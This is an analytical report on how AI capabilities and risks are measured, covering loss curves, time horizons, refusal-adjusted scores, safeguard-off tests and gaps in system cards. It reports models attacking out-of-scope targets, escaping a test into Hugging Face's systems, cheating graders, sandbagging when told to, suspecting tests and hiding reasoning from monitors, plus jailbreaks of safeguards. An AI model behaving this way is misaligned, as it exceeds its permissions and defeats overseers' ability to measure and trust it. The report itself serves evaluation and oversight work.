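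The LessWrong commenter gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI's jump was so large because the company fixed a two-year failure to scale up pretraining, applied two years of accumulated research at once and drew on computing capacity it had not yet exploited. gw offers this mundane explanation as the default hypothesis and does not claim to have proved it. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had similarly described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition. Pachocki's account is also compatible with gw's. He attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and compute investments and a smaller part to automation, though he adds that AI has made meaningful design contributions to the most recent models. If gw is right, part of the jump was a one-off recovery and the line should flatten again, though continued automation of research would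 work against that.

METR's staff liked the measure but did not treat it as sufficient. Ajeya Cotra called it "a natural metric to track" and hoped other companies would publish theirs. Her colleague Tenobrus, writing in a personal capacity, was unsure it was the right basis for limits but thought it much better than compute alone, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently. According to PYMNTS, Google DeepMind researchers cautioned that a low score does not prove a model is accurate.

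### The public forecasts, tested against the series

Outsiders have had to forecast from other evidence. The best-known is METR's time horizon, the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. According to *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026), the time horizon rose from 4 minutes for GPT-4 to 40 minutes for o1. In OpenAI's series, the losses of those two models differ by less than 0.01. The time horizon grew tenfold while pretraining hardly improved, because it reflects gains from reinforcement learning and reasoning.

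Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index also rose 90% faster from April 2024, and that METR's time horizons grew 40% faster from October 2024. It notes that both accelerations roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that three of four public measures accelerated. The exception, WeirdML V2, gives a model no outside tools and only five attempts to submit working code. Recent reinforcement learning has not focused on these conditions.

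The public measures therefore showed the acceleration of 2024, which did not appear at all in OpenAI's loss series, but they showed the one in 2026 much less clearly. Epoch AI says the frontier of its index has advanced linearly by 14 points a year since September 2024, and METR's November analysis, as 机器之心 summarises it, found no acceleration in the index on the scale of the fall in loss. There was a hint of acceleration in February, when METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at 12 hours, twice that of GPT-5.2 two months earlier. But the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours, because the model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite. Lee concluded that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration was real or a statistical artifact.

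A combined frontier can also hide a change at one company. In a recent comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist separated the Epoch index by developer and found that the rate of progress roughly doubled at OpenAI in 2024 and at Anthropic in late 2025. Because each company led the field after its own acceleration, the combined trend sped up only once. nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic's change came from the same gain from large-scale reinforcement learning, only later. If so, the public index did show something new in late 2025, but it was a different development from the one in OpenAI's loss.

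Commentators disagree about how clearly public data showed even that. nostalgebraist says the break at Anthropic is visible in the ordinary index. thezvi argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that public models alone could support a single step up at Mythos with an otherwise unchanged rate, but that this reading fails once Anthropic's internal models are included. Both could be right if the public data are too sparse to distinguish a step from a steeper slope.

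Public measures also come later than internal ones. A developer can measure a base model's loss before reinforcement learning begins, while outside testers usually have to wait for the finished product. Anthropic had an internal model with a loss of 0.238 in August 2026, and Fable 5.2, released in November, has a loss of 0.237, so an insider with the chart was about three months ahead. Anthropic and OpenAI did not publish their loss series until late in the year, so outsiders learned of OpenAI's February acceleration about nine months afterwards. Loss would give the public early warning only if companies published it as soon as they measured it.

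Outsiders can often see data-centre construction and announced spending well before the models that will use the chips, but like company-wide compute totals, these reveal little about any single run. Anthropic says that most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 operations each, which suggests that an estimate based on total spending could be far off. gw's explanation relies only on information that was public or commonly understood, including OpenAI's trouble with pretraining, but gw put it together after METR had published the plot. Someone with the same facts in January would have had reason to expect an improvement but no good way to predict when it would come or how large it would be.

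Companies also announce targets, such as OpenAI's aim of having an automated AI researcher by March 2028. A target is some evidence of what staff think possible, but the company chooses the definition, can move the date, and may be partly trying to impress investors and recruits. Pachocki's essay is more informative because it gives reasons. He thinks a sudden run of fundamental advances in pretraining is conceivable as soon as 2027, by analogy with what his models did in mathematics.

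Some of the newest evidence points to slower progress than the public charts imply. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares those charts with what OpenAI and Google have published about real work inside the companies. Between June and October 2026, the length of tasks that OpenAI's systems completed in practice at an 80% success rate grew much more slowly than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. Naam argues that benchmarks favour tasks a program can mark as right or wrong, while real work is messier. He says his critique uses little if any Anthropic data, because Anthropic has not released figures of the same detail and quality. Pretraining loss was falling at its fastest during those months, so a better base model does not seem to lead quickly to longer independent work, at least at OpenAI.

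### Forecasts that fail inside the company

A developer can be wrong at either step of the forecast even with all of its private data. If gw is right about OpenAI's two lost years, OpenAI had the curves, the chips and the staff but could not get the larger runs to work as it wanted during that time. Small runs may not reveal problems that appear only at full scale.

Predicting abilities from loss is less certain still. Pachocki writes that it was "not at all clear a priori" that the abilities he lists would appear at those levels of loss. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of AI development, responded that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which levels. thezvi questions whether loss explains so much of the mathematical results, since nearly everything about the models improved over the same period. OpenAI could test this by giving base models with different losses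 the same reinforcement learning and comparing them on open problems, an experiment that outsiders cannot run.

More private evidence does not always settle the matter. According to METR's report on Anthropic, much of the redacted evidence had several plausible readings, and researchers at both organizations were very unsure how to combine it. Pachocki's worry about the 0.68 to 0.70 window is more basic: OpenAI may not yet be testing for the abilities that will appear there. A company in that position could predict its next model's loss to two decimal places without knowing which dangerous skill to look for when training ends.

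## Model behaviour before safeguards are added

Once training ends, a company's staff can test what its model can do instead of predicting it. They can also test versions that no customer will use, including the base model, checkpoints from partway through post-training, and a helpful-only version, which has learned to follow instructions but not to refuse dangerous ones. They can switch off the classifiers, which are separate programs that block dangerous requests and answers, and read the raw chain of thought of any version that reasons before it answers. A public assessor has only the finished product, so their tests measure the model and its safeguards together.

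### What a public test measures

Suppose a model can complete 60% of a set of dangerous tasks but refuses 95% of them. If the refusals fall evenly across the tasks it can and can't do, its score in a public test is

0.60 × (1 − 0.95) = 0.03

or 3%. A model that can complete only 3% of the tasks and never refuses gets the same score.

A tester who counts refusals can tell the two models apart but still learns little about what the first one can do. The first model attempts five of 100 tasks and completes three. If it refuses at random, that result is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 15% to 95%. Without that assumption, the tester knows only that the model can do between 3 and 98 of the 100 tasks.

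Some refusals are also hard to spot. According to the security company SOCRadar, when a classifier blocks a question to Anthropic's Fable 5, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead. SOCRadar cites early Anthropic data showing that more than 95% of sessions involve no switch. But a test made up of dangerous questions would trigger the switch far more often, and a careless tester could record Opus 4.8's ability as Fable 5's.

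Developers run into the same problem when they test versions that still refuse. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives each of its biology scores twice, once as measured and once with every refusal counted as a success, and compares both with a threshold based on how well human experts do.

| Test | Score as measured | Refusals counted as successes | Expert threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 55.78% | 63.11% | 31% |
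| Laboratory protocols, open-ended | 41.36% | 45.37% | 54% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 63.33% | 90.00% | 80% |

Refusals affected the verdict only on the third test. It has 60 questions, so the percentages correspond to 38 correct answers, 16 refusals or partial answers, and 6 errors. Astra needed to get 10 of those 16 right to reach the threshold. It was right on 86% of the questions it attempted, so it would probably have reached the threshold unless the questions it refused were much harder. OpenAI counts the result as above the threshold.

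Counting refusals as correct is a sensible precaution, but it makes a model look more capable the more it refuses, and a model that refused everything would score 100%. OpenAI attributes the large jumps in some of Astra's reported scores mostly to its safety training. A helpful-only version would have attempted the 16 questions, and no adjustment would have been needed.

### When the safeguards no longer apply

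The two models that score 3% are equally dangerous only while the first one's safeguards hold. If a user gets past those safeguards, the first model completes 60% of the tasks, while the second still completes 3%.

Users can get past a model's safeguards. In December 2025 the UK government announced that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had found a way round the safeguards of every system it tested (Department for Science, Innovation & Technology, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*). Protection was improving, though, and the time AISI's testers needed to find a universal jailbreak, a general method of defeating a model's safety rules, had risen from minutes to several hours between model generations. In February 2026 AISI described an automated technique that generates such jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. OpenAI has since reported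 that Astra resists jailbreaks much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

Users can get past some refusals by repeating the request. If a model refuses 95% of the time and each attempt is independent, a user needs 20 attempts on average to get an answer. The Decoder reports that AISI got past the refusals of DeepSeek V4-Pro, a model whose weights anyone can download, just by trying again. A company that hosts its own model can notice the repeated requests and close the account.

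Someone who steals a model's weights can run the model on their own computers, without the company's filters and account controls. Refusal training remains in the weights, but the thief can try to train it away. Filtering the training data should give more durable protection, but AISI reported in October 2026 that this method was effective in open-weight protein models and would not necessarily survive further training.

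Companies also offer less restricted versions. Anthropic offers the same underlying model as Fable 5 and Mythos 5, with different safeguards, so public tests of Fable 5 are weak evidence of what a Mythos 5 customer can do. Anthropic can also loosen a product's restrictions over time. SOCRadar reports that the company set Fable 5's classifiers strictly at launch and plans to reduce the number of harmless requests they block.

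### Results with safeguards off

In September 2026 AISI published a test of GPT-6 Astra that it had run before the model's release, with the cyber classifiers off. AISI gave the model difficult security exercises in a simulated environment where internet access appeared to have been left on by accident and earlier attempts at the task had failed. Other AI models simulated every tool's responses, so Astra could not reach any real system. AISI wanted to know how often Astra would launch a supply-chain attack on targets outside the exercise, reaching them through software they rely on.

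According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), GPT-5.5 never completed a supply chain attack, GPT-5.6 Sol completed one in 6.3% of its runs, and Astra did in 29.2%. After AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed, local systems were in scope, Astra still occasionally completed an attack.

OpenAI's system card, published three weeks earlier, has lower figures from AISI's testing. Astra showed the behaviour in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. Neither OpenAI nor Help Net Security explains the gap between 12% and 29.2%, which might come from a different mix of exercises or way of counting. The comparison between models is therefore more informative than either of Astra's rates alone.

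Even that comparison depends on the test. OpenAI gave both models very hard hacking problems and planted an easier target nearby that they had no permission to attack. Without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the forbidden target in 55.4% of cases at maximum reasoning effort, while Astra never did. Astra therefore looks better behaved than its predecessor in OpenAI's test and worse in AISI's, so a public assessor who saw only one result could draw the wrong conclusion about the trend.

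A later test measured ability more than restraint. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted weakness, and expected no model released in 2026 to breach it. On December 1, AISI announced that two OpenAI models had done so with their safeguards disabled. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The median successful run cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

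Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists several conditions that favoured the models. No human or AI team responded to the intrusion, AISI had turned off one of the standard protections for technical reasons, and a configuration mistake let the models start closer to their goal than AISI intended. But AISI thinks a larger budget, better supporting software or a human guide could improve the models' results.

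For biological and chemical weapons, the public has Anthropic's judgement but no comparable score. In the June 2026 system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic treats the model as able to help with known weapons but not as having crossed its threshold for novel ones. It says this judgement is much less clear than for earlier models, and it thinks Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". Such actors can already hire specialists, so this is a stronger claim than saying the model would help a beginner. Anthropic doesn't put a number on the uplift, and public testers can't measure it with Fable 5 because Anthropic's classifiers block much of the relevant biology.

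### What raw reasoning and checkpoints add

A model's actions alone don't always show whether it made a mistake or knowingly broke a rule. In AISI's supply-chain test, Astra often asked for permission before attacking and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. Sometimes it then went ahead, which could pass for a misunderstanding, but in some cases its raw chain of thought shows that it had recognized the reply as automated.

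Raw reasoning also helps testers judge whether a good result is informative. Bengio and colleagues warn that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. OpenAI checked for this kind of test awareness by replaying more than 54,000 of its employees' past coding tasks with simulated tools. Astra's reasoning suggested that it suspected a test in 9.6% of runs, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator that looks for deception, found such signs in 50.6% of Astra's runs at maximum reasoning effort. Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way.

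Outsiders who can't see a model's raw reasoning have to rely on summaries, and those may be missing. OpenAI reports that up to 80% of the reasoning summaries were missing in AISI's long simulated cyber runs.

Reading a model's reasoning works only if the model writes down what matters. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for Astra acknowledges that the model controls its reasoning text better than its predecessor did and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. In one experiment, OpenAI told models to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge and to hide that they were doing so. A monitor that read only the reasoning caught nearly 100% of GPT-5.6 Sol's deliberate errors but less than 11% of Astra's. Astra was following instructions, so the experiment doesn't show that it underperforms without being told to. But OpenAI concedes that it probably couldn't reliably catch a model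 that did. If that happened, the 60% in the example above could be too low, even in the company's own tests.

Training that penalizes deception can make a model honest or teach it to hide its deception, and the finished models may look alike. Intermediate checkpoints can help staff tell which happened, because they show how the behaviour changed during training. Staff can give an early and a late checkpoint two sets of tasks, one that is obviously a test and one that resembles ordinary work. If the late checkpoint no longer mentions tests but still behaves better when the test is obvious, training has probably removed the remarks but not the model's awareness of being tested.

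OpenAI tracked how often its model Astra reasoned about its overseers and then acted on that reasoning in ways that undermined a test, and how this changed over training. OpenAI says it did so because such reasoning may not remain legible in the finished model. It also found that Astra's control over its reasoning text grew during reinforcement learning, which had not happened with earlier models. OpenAI is fairly confident that it did not directly reward or penalize the reasoning to any significant degree, and is still looking for the cause.

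METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol with access to its raw reasoning and to a version without safeguards. The model's cheating made METR's time-horizon estimate too uncertain to rely on. METR found it reassuring that the model cheated and concealed misbehaviour fairly openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. METR said it could become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to evade detection.

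Astra fits that description in several respects. It misbehaved less than GPT-5.6 Sol in most of OpenAI's tests, but it also revealed less in its reasoning and more often mentioned being tested in the replayed coding tasks. OpenAI has two main pieces of evidence that the improvement is real. It built some of the tests after training had finished, and Astra still received about 57% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour when OpenAI excluded every task in which either model showed signs of suspecting a test. But that check misses any suspicion a model doesn't write down. Results from a series of checkpoints would be better evidence, and *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) recommends for a similar reason that outside evaluators examine a model's alignment throughout its lifecycle. Most outside evaluations have tested only particular checkpoints through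 a remote connection.

### Whether these results overstate the risk

Companies can object that the public never uses the model tested. TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* reports that, after the Zero Energy result, OpenAI pointed out that AISI had tested a pre-release version and that the released model had stricter safeguards against high-risk cyber assistance. AISI accepts part of this argument, saying that a real attacker would have to deal with safeguards and monitoring, gain initial access to a network, and avoid or outpace its defenders.

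A 60% success rate in the laboratory does not predict a 60% success rate for customers, but a model can do harm without reaching the public. In July 2026, AI agents broke out of one of OpenAI's internal cybersecurity tests and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Tests without safeguards also do not always overstate what a model can do. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI describes its Zero Energy results as the models' minimum capabilities.

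The risk of misuse by customers depends on both the model's ability and how often people get past its safeguards. If determined users got past them in 10% of attempts, the model that refuses 95% of dangerous tasks would succeed in 0.9 × 3% + 0.1 × 60% = 8.7% of attempts, and the one that never refuses would still succeed in 3%. If the safeguards failed half the time, the first figure would be 31.5%. Outsiders can estimate how often the safeguards fail by attacking the released product. Unless one of their attacks works reliably, the 60% has to come from the developer or from an evaluator with access to the model without its safeguards.

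## Internal test results behind published safety reports

Developers report their test results in system cards, where one sentence may summarize weeks of runs. How far a reader can trust that sentence often depends on records the company keeps, such as the number of attempts and the runs its staff discarded. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) contains a good example, the result OpenAI relied on most to keep its flagship model, GPT-5.6 Sol, out of its highest category of cyber risk.

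### How OpenAI ruled out "Critical"

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for managing severe risks, rates dangerous capabilities as High or Critical. In cybersecurity, a High model removes existing bottlenecks to attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. A Critical model can write working exploits for unknown flaws "in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention", or plan and carry out novel attacks on such systems when given only a broad goal.

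OpenAI tested for the Critical level with an internal evaluation called VulnLMP. Staff give the model the source code of real, widely used software and tools that can keep many lines of investigation going for days. The model looks for a flaw, tries to reproduce it and then tries to turn it into an attack. A crash counts only as a lead until a separate verifier has proof that the flaw gives an attacker some control.

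Sol found credible memory flaws and in some cases gained partial control of the program. In one of those cases, it used a flaw that its predecessor, GPT-5.5, had only managed to crash the program with. Sol never produced a complete working exploit. OpenAI attributes this mainly to poor judgement about which leads deserved more work, and treats the result as evidence that Sol is High but not Critical.

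| Part of the result | What OpenAI prints | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Targets | Hardened, widely deployed software, including browsers | Their number and names |
| Attempts | Campaigns that lasted several days | The number of runs and the share that found a serious flaw |
| Elicitation | High computing budgets and parallel lines of work | The budget per run and how often staff stepped in |
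| Model version | GPT-5.6 Sol | The checkpoint, and whether it refused any steps |
| Discarded runs | Nothing | Whether there were any, and why |
| Evidence | A description of the strongest runs | Transcripts and the verifier's findings |
| Threshold | The definition of Critical | How many exploits, in which systems, would meet it |

Naming a browser with an unrepaired flaw would help attackers, but publishing the number of runs probably wouldn't. Without that number, readers can't tell whether the "strongest runs" were three out of five or three out of 5,000. OpenAI also says that staff supervised and redirected the campaigns. Sol's failure is stronger evidence against Critical if they steered it towards promising flaws, because it fell short even with help, and weaker evidence if they cut off slow lines of work to save computing time.

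OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026) reports the VulnLMP result for the earlier model in almost the same words. Comparing the two documents shows that Sol wasted fewer tokens and got further with one flaw, but not how much closer it came to a full exploit. OpenAI applied Sol's result to the two smaller GPT-5.6 models, Terra and Luna, because they did worse on easier cyber tests. That is reasonable, but it means the verdict on them rests on Sol's runs.

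Outside testing provides limited evidence about OpenAI's rating. Irregular, a security company, gave Sol 197 challenges that involved finding and exploiting unknown flaws in current software and hardware, and Sol solved 19. One flaw it found would let users with read-only access change or delete data in a widely deployed database. Irregular still saw limitations against hardened targets, which supports OpenAI's rating. But the definition of Critical doesn't specify how many systems count as "many", so OpenAI has to judge how much such discoveries count.

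OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel, advises on whether the safeguards are good enough for release. It works from a fuller report that OpenAI does not publish, partly because the details could help attackers. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades companies on their safety practices, recommends that OpenAI remove its leadership's power to override the group.

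### How much a failure proves

A test with no successes puts a ceiling on the model's true success rate, and the ceiling depends on the number of attempts. If a model succeeds with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance that it fails n times in a row is (1 − p)^n. The highest rate that leaves at least a 5% chance of seeing only failures is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

This one-sided 95% bound is about 26% for 10 attempts, 3% for 100, and 0.3% for 1,000. An attacker may not need a high success rate, since a model that succeeds 3% of the time has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 tries.

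The bound accounts only for chance in the test results, not for better tools, a larger budget or a more skilful prompt, any of which could raise p itself.

AISI ran Sol 10 times on a simulated attack called Doing Life. Sol never completed it, but with so few attempts, the upper bound on its success rate is still 26%. It reached step 21 of 23 in three attempts, so a true rate well above zero is quite plausible. On Irregular's hardest challenges, Sol solved none of nine and GPT-5.5 solved none of 12. If those challenges are typical of their kind, the upper bounds on the models' success rates are 28% and 22%.

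Safety reports also need to state how many trials succeeded. In April, OpenAI published results for 15 simulated network attacks and marked a model PASS if it succeeded at least once in 16 trials, so one success would earn the same mark as 16. On a scenario called Firewall Evasion, GPT-5.3-Codex passed, GPT-5.4 failed and GPT-5.5 passed. A model with a steady 5% success rate would pass about 56% of the time, so chance could easily produce that sequence. All three models failed another scenario, CA/DNS Hijacking, but 16 failures in 16 trials are compatible with a success rate of up to 17%. OpenAI could have printed the number of successes in the same space as PASS or FAIL.

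### Choices that change a score

Evaluators often count a task as solved if the model succeeds at least once in k attempts, a measure called pass@k. For a task that a model solves 10% of the time, pass@1 is 10% and pass@12 is 72%. AISI reported that GPT-5.5 scored 66.7% at pass@1 and 90.5% at pass@5 on the institute's expert-level cyber tasks. A user making a single request would get results closer to the pass@1 score, but a persistent attacker could get closer to the pass@5 score.

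Test results also depend on how much effort a model is allowed to use. AISI let GPT-5.5 use up to 50 million tokens per attempt on short cyber tasks and 100 million on simulated networks, and its performance was still improving at those limits. OpenAI therefore calls its own capability scores lower bounds. OpenAI says in *GPT 5 6 August Updates* that it runs capability tests at maximum reasoning effort but safety tests, such as those for disallowed content, at the lowest setting it offers. It says the low setting represents most use, but a determined attacker could choose a higher one.

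Repeating a test can also change the result. AISI's other simulated network, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. The April card reports that GPT-5.5 completed it in one of 10 attempts, while the July card reports two of 10 and doesn't explain the difference. Sol completed it in seven of 10. The exact 95% intervals are 3% to 56% for two successes and 35% to 93% for seven, so Sol is probably better, but how much better is very uncertain.

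OpenAI sometimes revises the thresholds as well as the tests. Between April and July, it lowered the threshold for concern on a protein-binding test from 50% to 30% and raised the one on a DNA-design test from an 80% to a 90% win rate over an existing tool. It based the new thresholds on a survey of 20 independent experts and its own specialists' judgement. Sol scored 7.6% on the protein test and 13.7% on the DNA test, below both the old and new thresholds. A model that scored 85% on the DNA test would have been above the old threshold but below the new one.

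Developers can also drop tests between reports. The April card's case that GPT-5.5 was below High in AI self-improvement included OpenAI-Proof Q&A, a set of 20 problems that had each taken an OpenAI team more than a day to solve. The best of the three models compared scored 5.8%. In July OpenAI dropped the test because a review had found that some of the problems could not be solved under the test conditions. The low scores were therefore partly due to flaws in the test, although OpenAI had other evidence for its verdict. The July card also omits the 15 simulated cyberattacks from April, so there is no new result for the scenario that every earlier model failed.

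OpenAI is similarly selective with outside testers' results. Its system card's summary of tests by SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risk, mostly covers Sol's high scores and its limitations in judgement. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* adds that Sol refused only 66% of high-risk biology prompts, while the best models refuse more than 90%. The comparison may be unfair to Sol, because OpenAI had switched off its biology filters for SecureBio's tests and the best models reach 90% with the help of such filters. Still, the system card's summary omits the 66% figure.

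### METR's three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR tried to measure Sol's time horizon and got three very different estimates from the same runs. OpenAI gave METR Sol's raw reasoning, a version without safeguards, remote access to the final checkpoint, setup instructions for its Codex coding system, and updated answers to a risk questionnaire. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement that required OpenAI's approval of the published text.

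The difficulty was cheating, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task forbids. On one task, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests that would grade it. On another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with its standard agent software.

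| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | – |

The rule for scoring cheats can substantially change a model's measured time horizon. Suppose a model makes 20 attempts at tasks that take a skilled person about 20 hours. It solves six honestly, fails eight and cheats on six. Its success rate is 30% if cheats count as failures, 43% if the tester discards them and 60% if they count as successes. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the success rate falls to half, so this model's horizon is above 20 hours if cheats count as successes and below 20 hours under the other two rules.

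Each rule also assumes something about what would have happened without the cheating. Counting cheats as failures assumes that the model could not have solved those tasks honestly, which is probably too harsh. Counting them as successes credits the model with work it didn't do. Discarding them assumes that the remaining attempts are representative, but it left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate. The upper limit of 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work, reflects how little data remained. Cheating that METR did not detect counts as success under all three rules.

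Testers can sometimes close the loophole and run the task again. Anthropic did this with BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online, after finding that Claude Opus 4.6 had reached 11 answers by unintended routes in one configuration. When Anthropic reran those problems with the leaks removed, eight of the 11 answers were still correct, so marking them all as failures would have understated the model's ability. But in another configuration Anthropic marked three such answers wrong, and it re-verified only the best-scoring setup of that type. Re-running METR's longest tasks would cost far more, and a model could find a new loophole.

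METR considers none of its three figures a robust measurement. It relied instead on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared, and on the general trend, to conclude that Sol was not far beyond other leading models and would not enable fully automated AI research. The system card's summary reports the cheating and METR's doubts, but readers have to follow a link to find the three figures. Printing only "11.3 hours" would have been worse, because readers could not have told from it that another scoring rule would make the figure more than 20 times larger.

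### Models that suspect a test

Even complete run records have limits if the model behaves differently when it suspects it is being tested. According to IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*, a model might do this because a high score for dangerous abilities could lead to retraining or withdrawal, or because it may have to appear safe to be released.

Apollo Research's figures in OpenAI's April card show that newer models more often wrote that they might be in an alignment test. This happened in 11.7% of samples for a pre-release version of GPT-5.3-Codex, 17.3% for GPT-5.4 and 22.1% for GPT-5.5. In one of Apollo's tests, GPT-5.5 had an incentive to score below 50% but still got 99.6% of the answers right. This is not good evidence that it doesn't hide its abilities, because it voiced suspicion in 52% of those samples and in none of the samples without the incentive. The incentive itself seems to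 have made the model suspect a test.

In July, Apollo's figure was 16% for Sol and 43% for a GPT-5.5 checkpoint. The April card gave 22.1% for GPT-5.5. OpenAI does not explain the difference between the two GPT-5.5 figures, which might come from a different checkpoint, set of tasks or cutoff for what counts as suspicion. Sol's figure is nearly two-thirds lower than the July figure for GPT-5.5 but only modestly lower than the April one.

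Other results in the same document point the other way. OpenAI used one of its models to search Sol's reasoning for "metagaming", its term for thinking about how a grader or monitor will judge the work, and found slightly more of it than in GPT-5.5. AISI found signs of test awareness in 3.2% of samples in one sabotage test and 9% in another. No single rate summarizes these figures, because awareness depends heavily on how artificial the test looks.

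Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that even a fall in the rate is ambiguous, because Sol may just have been less likely to write its suspicion down. The high rate that Apollo later found in GPT-6 Astra at least suggests that suspicion hadn't gone away. A model can also suspect a test but misjudge its purpose. In one of Apollo's assessments, Sol was completely wrong about the purpose in about 70% of samples, so its suspicion could have distorted the results in either direction.

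OpenAI recommends treating a test in which the model voices such thoughts much like one whose questions leaked into its training data. Its most promising remedy is to replay real past sessions, as it later did with Astra. Sol showed almost no metagaming when tested this way. But users rarely ask for help with a catastrophic attack, so testers still have to invent those scenarios, and the model may notice that they are invented.

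### The version tested and the version released

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on April 23, 2026. SecureBio had tested two earlier checkpoints between April 2 and 9 that differed slightly from the released model. It planned to repeat its tests and report any differences.

The gap was more serious for the cyber safeguards. AISI's experts took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, including in long sessions where the model acts on its own. OpenAI then changed the safeguards several times. AISI could not verify the final configuration because the version it received had a configuration problem, according to OpenAI, which released the model without that verification.

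Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) argues that the public had only OpenAI's word that the safeguards worked. Its author, Shakeel Hashim, accepts that they may have been robust and that account monitoring adds protection, but objects that no independent body had established this and that OpenAI alone decided on the release. OpenAI had some evidence of its own, and outside teams had also attacked the safeguards. The launch configuration blocked every serious cyber jailbreak that those teams had found and OpenAI had verified, but this shows only that OpenAI had fixed the weaknesses it knew about.

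AISI had more opportunity to test GPT-5.6 and found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing, often within hours. OpenAI worked to block each one before launch, but AISI still expected further testing to find similar ones. OpenAI's own automated search found a jailbreak that let the model solve 10% of a set of hacking tasks with the safeguards on. After further changes, the same jailbreak let it solve none. That result covers one known attack, and repeating the test would not put an upper limit on the success rate of a new one.

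OpenAI also uses replays to forecast how a model will behave after release. For Sol, it forecast that the rate of disallowed sexual content would rise from 0.05% to 0.07%. OpenAI tried to compare its April forecasts for GPT-5.5 with what happened, but it had changed its methods too much for a fair comparison. It promised to make such comparisons possible in future cards. Until then, outsiders cannot check the forecasts against the released product's behaviour.

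### What the leading companies do publish

Many developers publish much less. The Future of Life Institute had seven independent experts grade nine companies on evidence collected up to June 3, 2026, before the GPT-5.6 card appeared. For risk assessment, which covers dangerous-capability tests and outside testing, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C+. OpenAI led narrowly because of its broader set of tests and its work with external evaluators. Meta received a D+ and xAI a D−, while Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The Institute found that xAI had published no data on its models' ability to do AI research.

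The grades for information sharing were higher. Anthropic got a B+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a B−. These grades measure published practice, supplemented by a survey that five of the companies answered, so a company that tested thoroughly in secret would still score badly. The experts also couldn't check how many runs a reported result was based on.

More detail about each run would not make up for tests that nobody has thought of. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT 5.5*, called that model's published tests "pretty thin" and doubted that they would catch a new dangerous capability. He relied more on how people were reacting to the model, and proposed that every developer run all the tests that any of them runs. Outsiders could then compare the scores, provided the companies also agreed on how many attempts to allow and how to treat cheating.

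## Unreleased models and models used inside the company

Companies normally publish a system card when a model goes on sale. By then, their staff may have been using the model for weeks. Some models go through the same tests but never go on sale. Outsiders learn about these models from a few dated statements, a series of mathematical results, a large leak to the press and one assessment that covered several companies.

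### Two groups and two definitions

An unreleased model is one that the public can't use, because the company hasn't released it yet or never will. It may do no work, like a checkpoint that engineers test once and abandon. An internally deployed model does work inside the company that built it, even if the public can also use it, as when a model on public sale also writes the company's training code. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was both unreleased and internally deployed in March 2026, when the company's staff were using it and its customers were not.

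Researchers define internal deployment in two ways. Charnock and colleagues count a model as internally deployed if its developer uses it for "privileged tasks", which materially shape the company's AI research, development or infrastructure. Examples are writing machine-learning code, generating training data, evaluating other models and doing safety research. Charnock and colleagues note that earlier papers instead count a system as internally deployed if only the organisation that developed it can use it.

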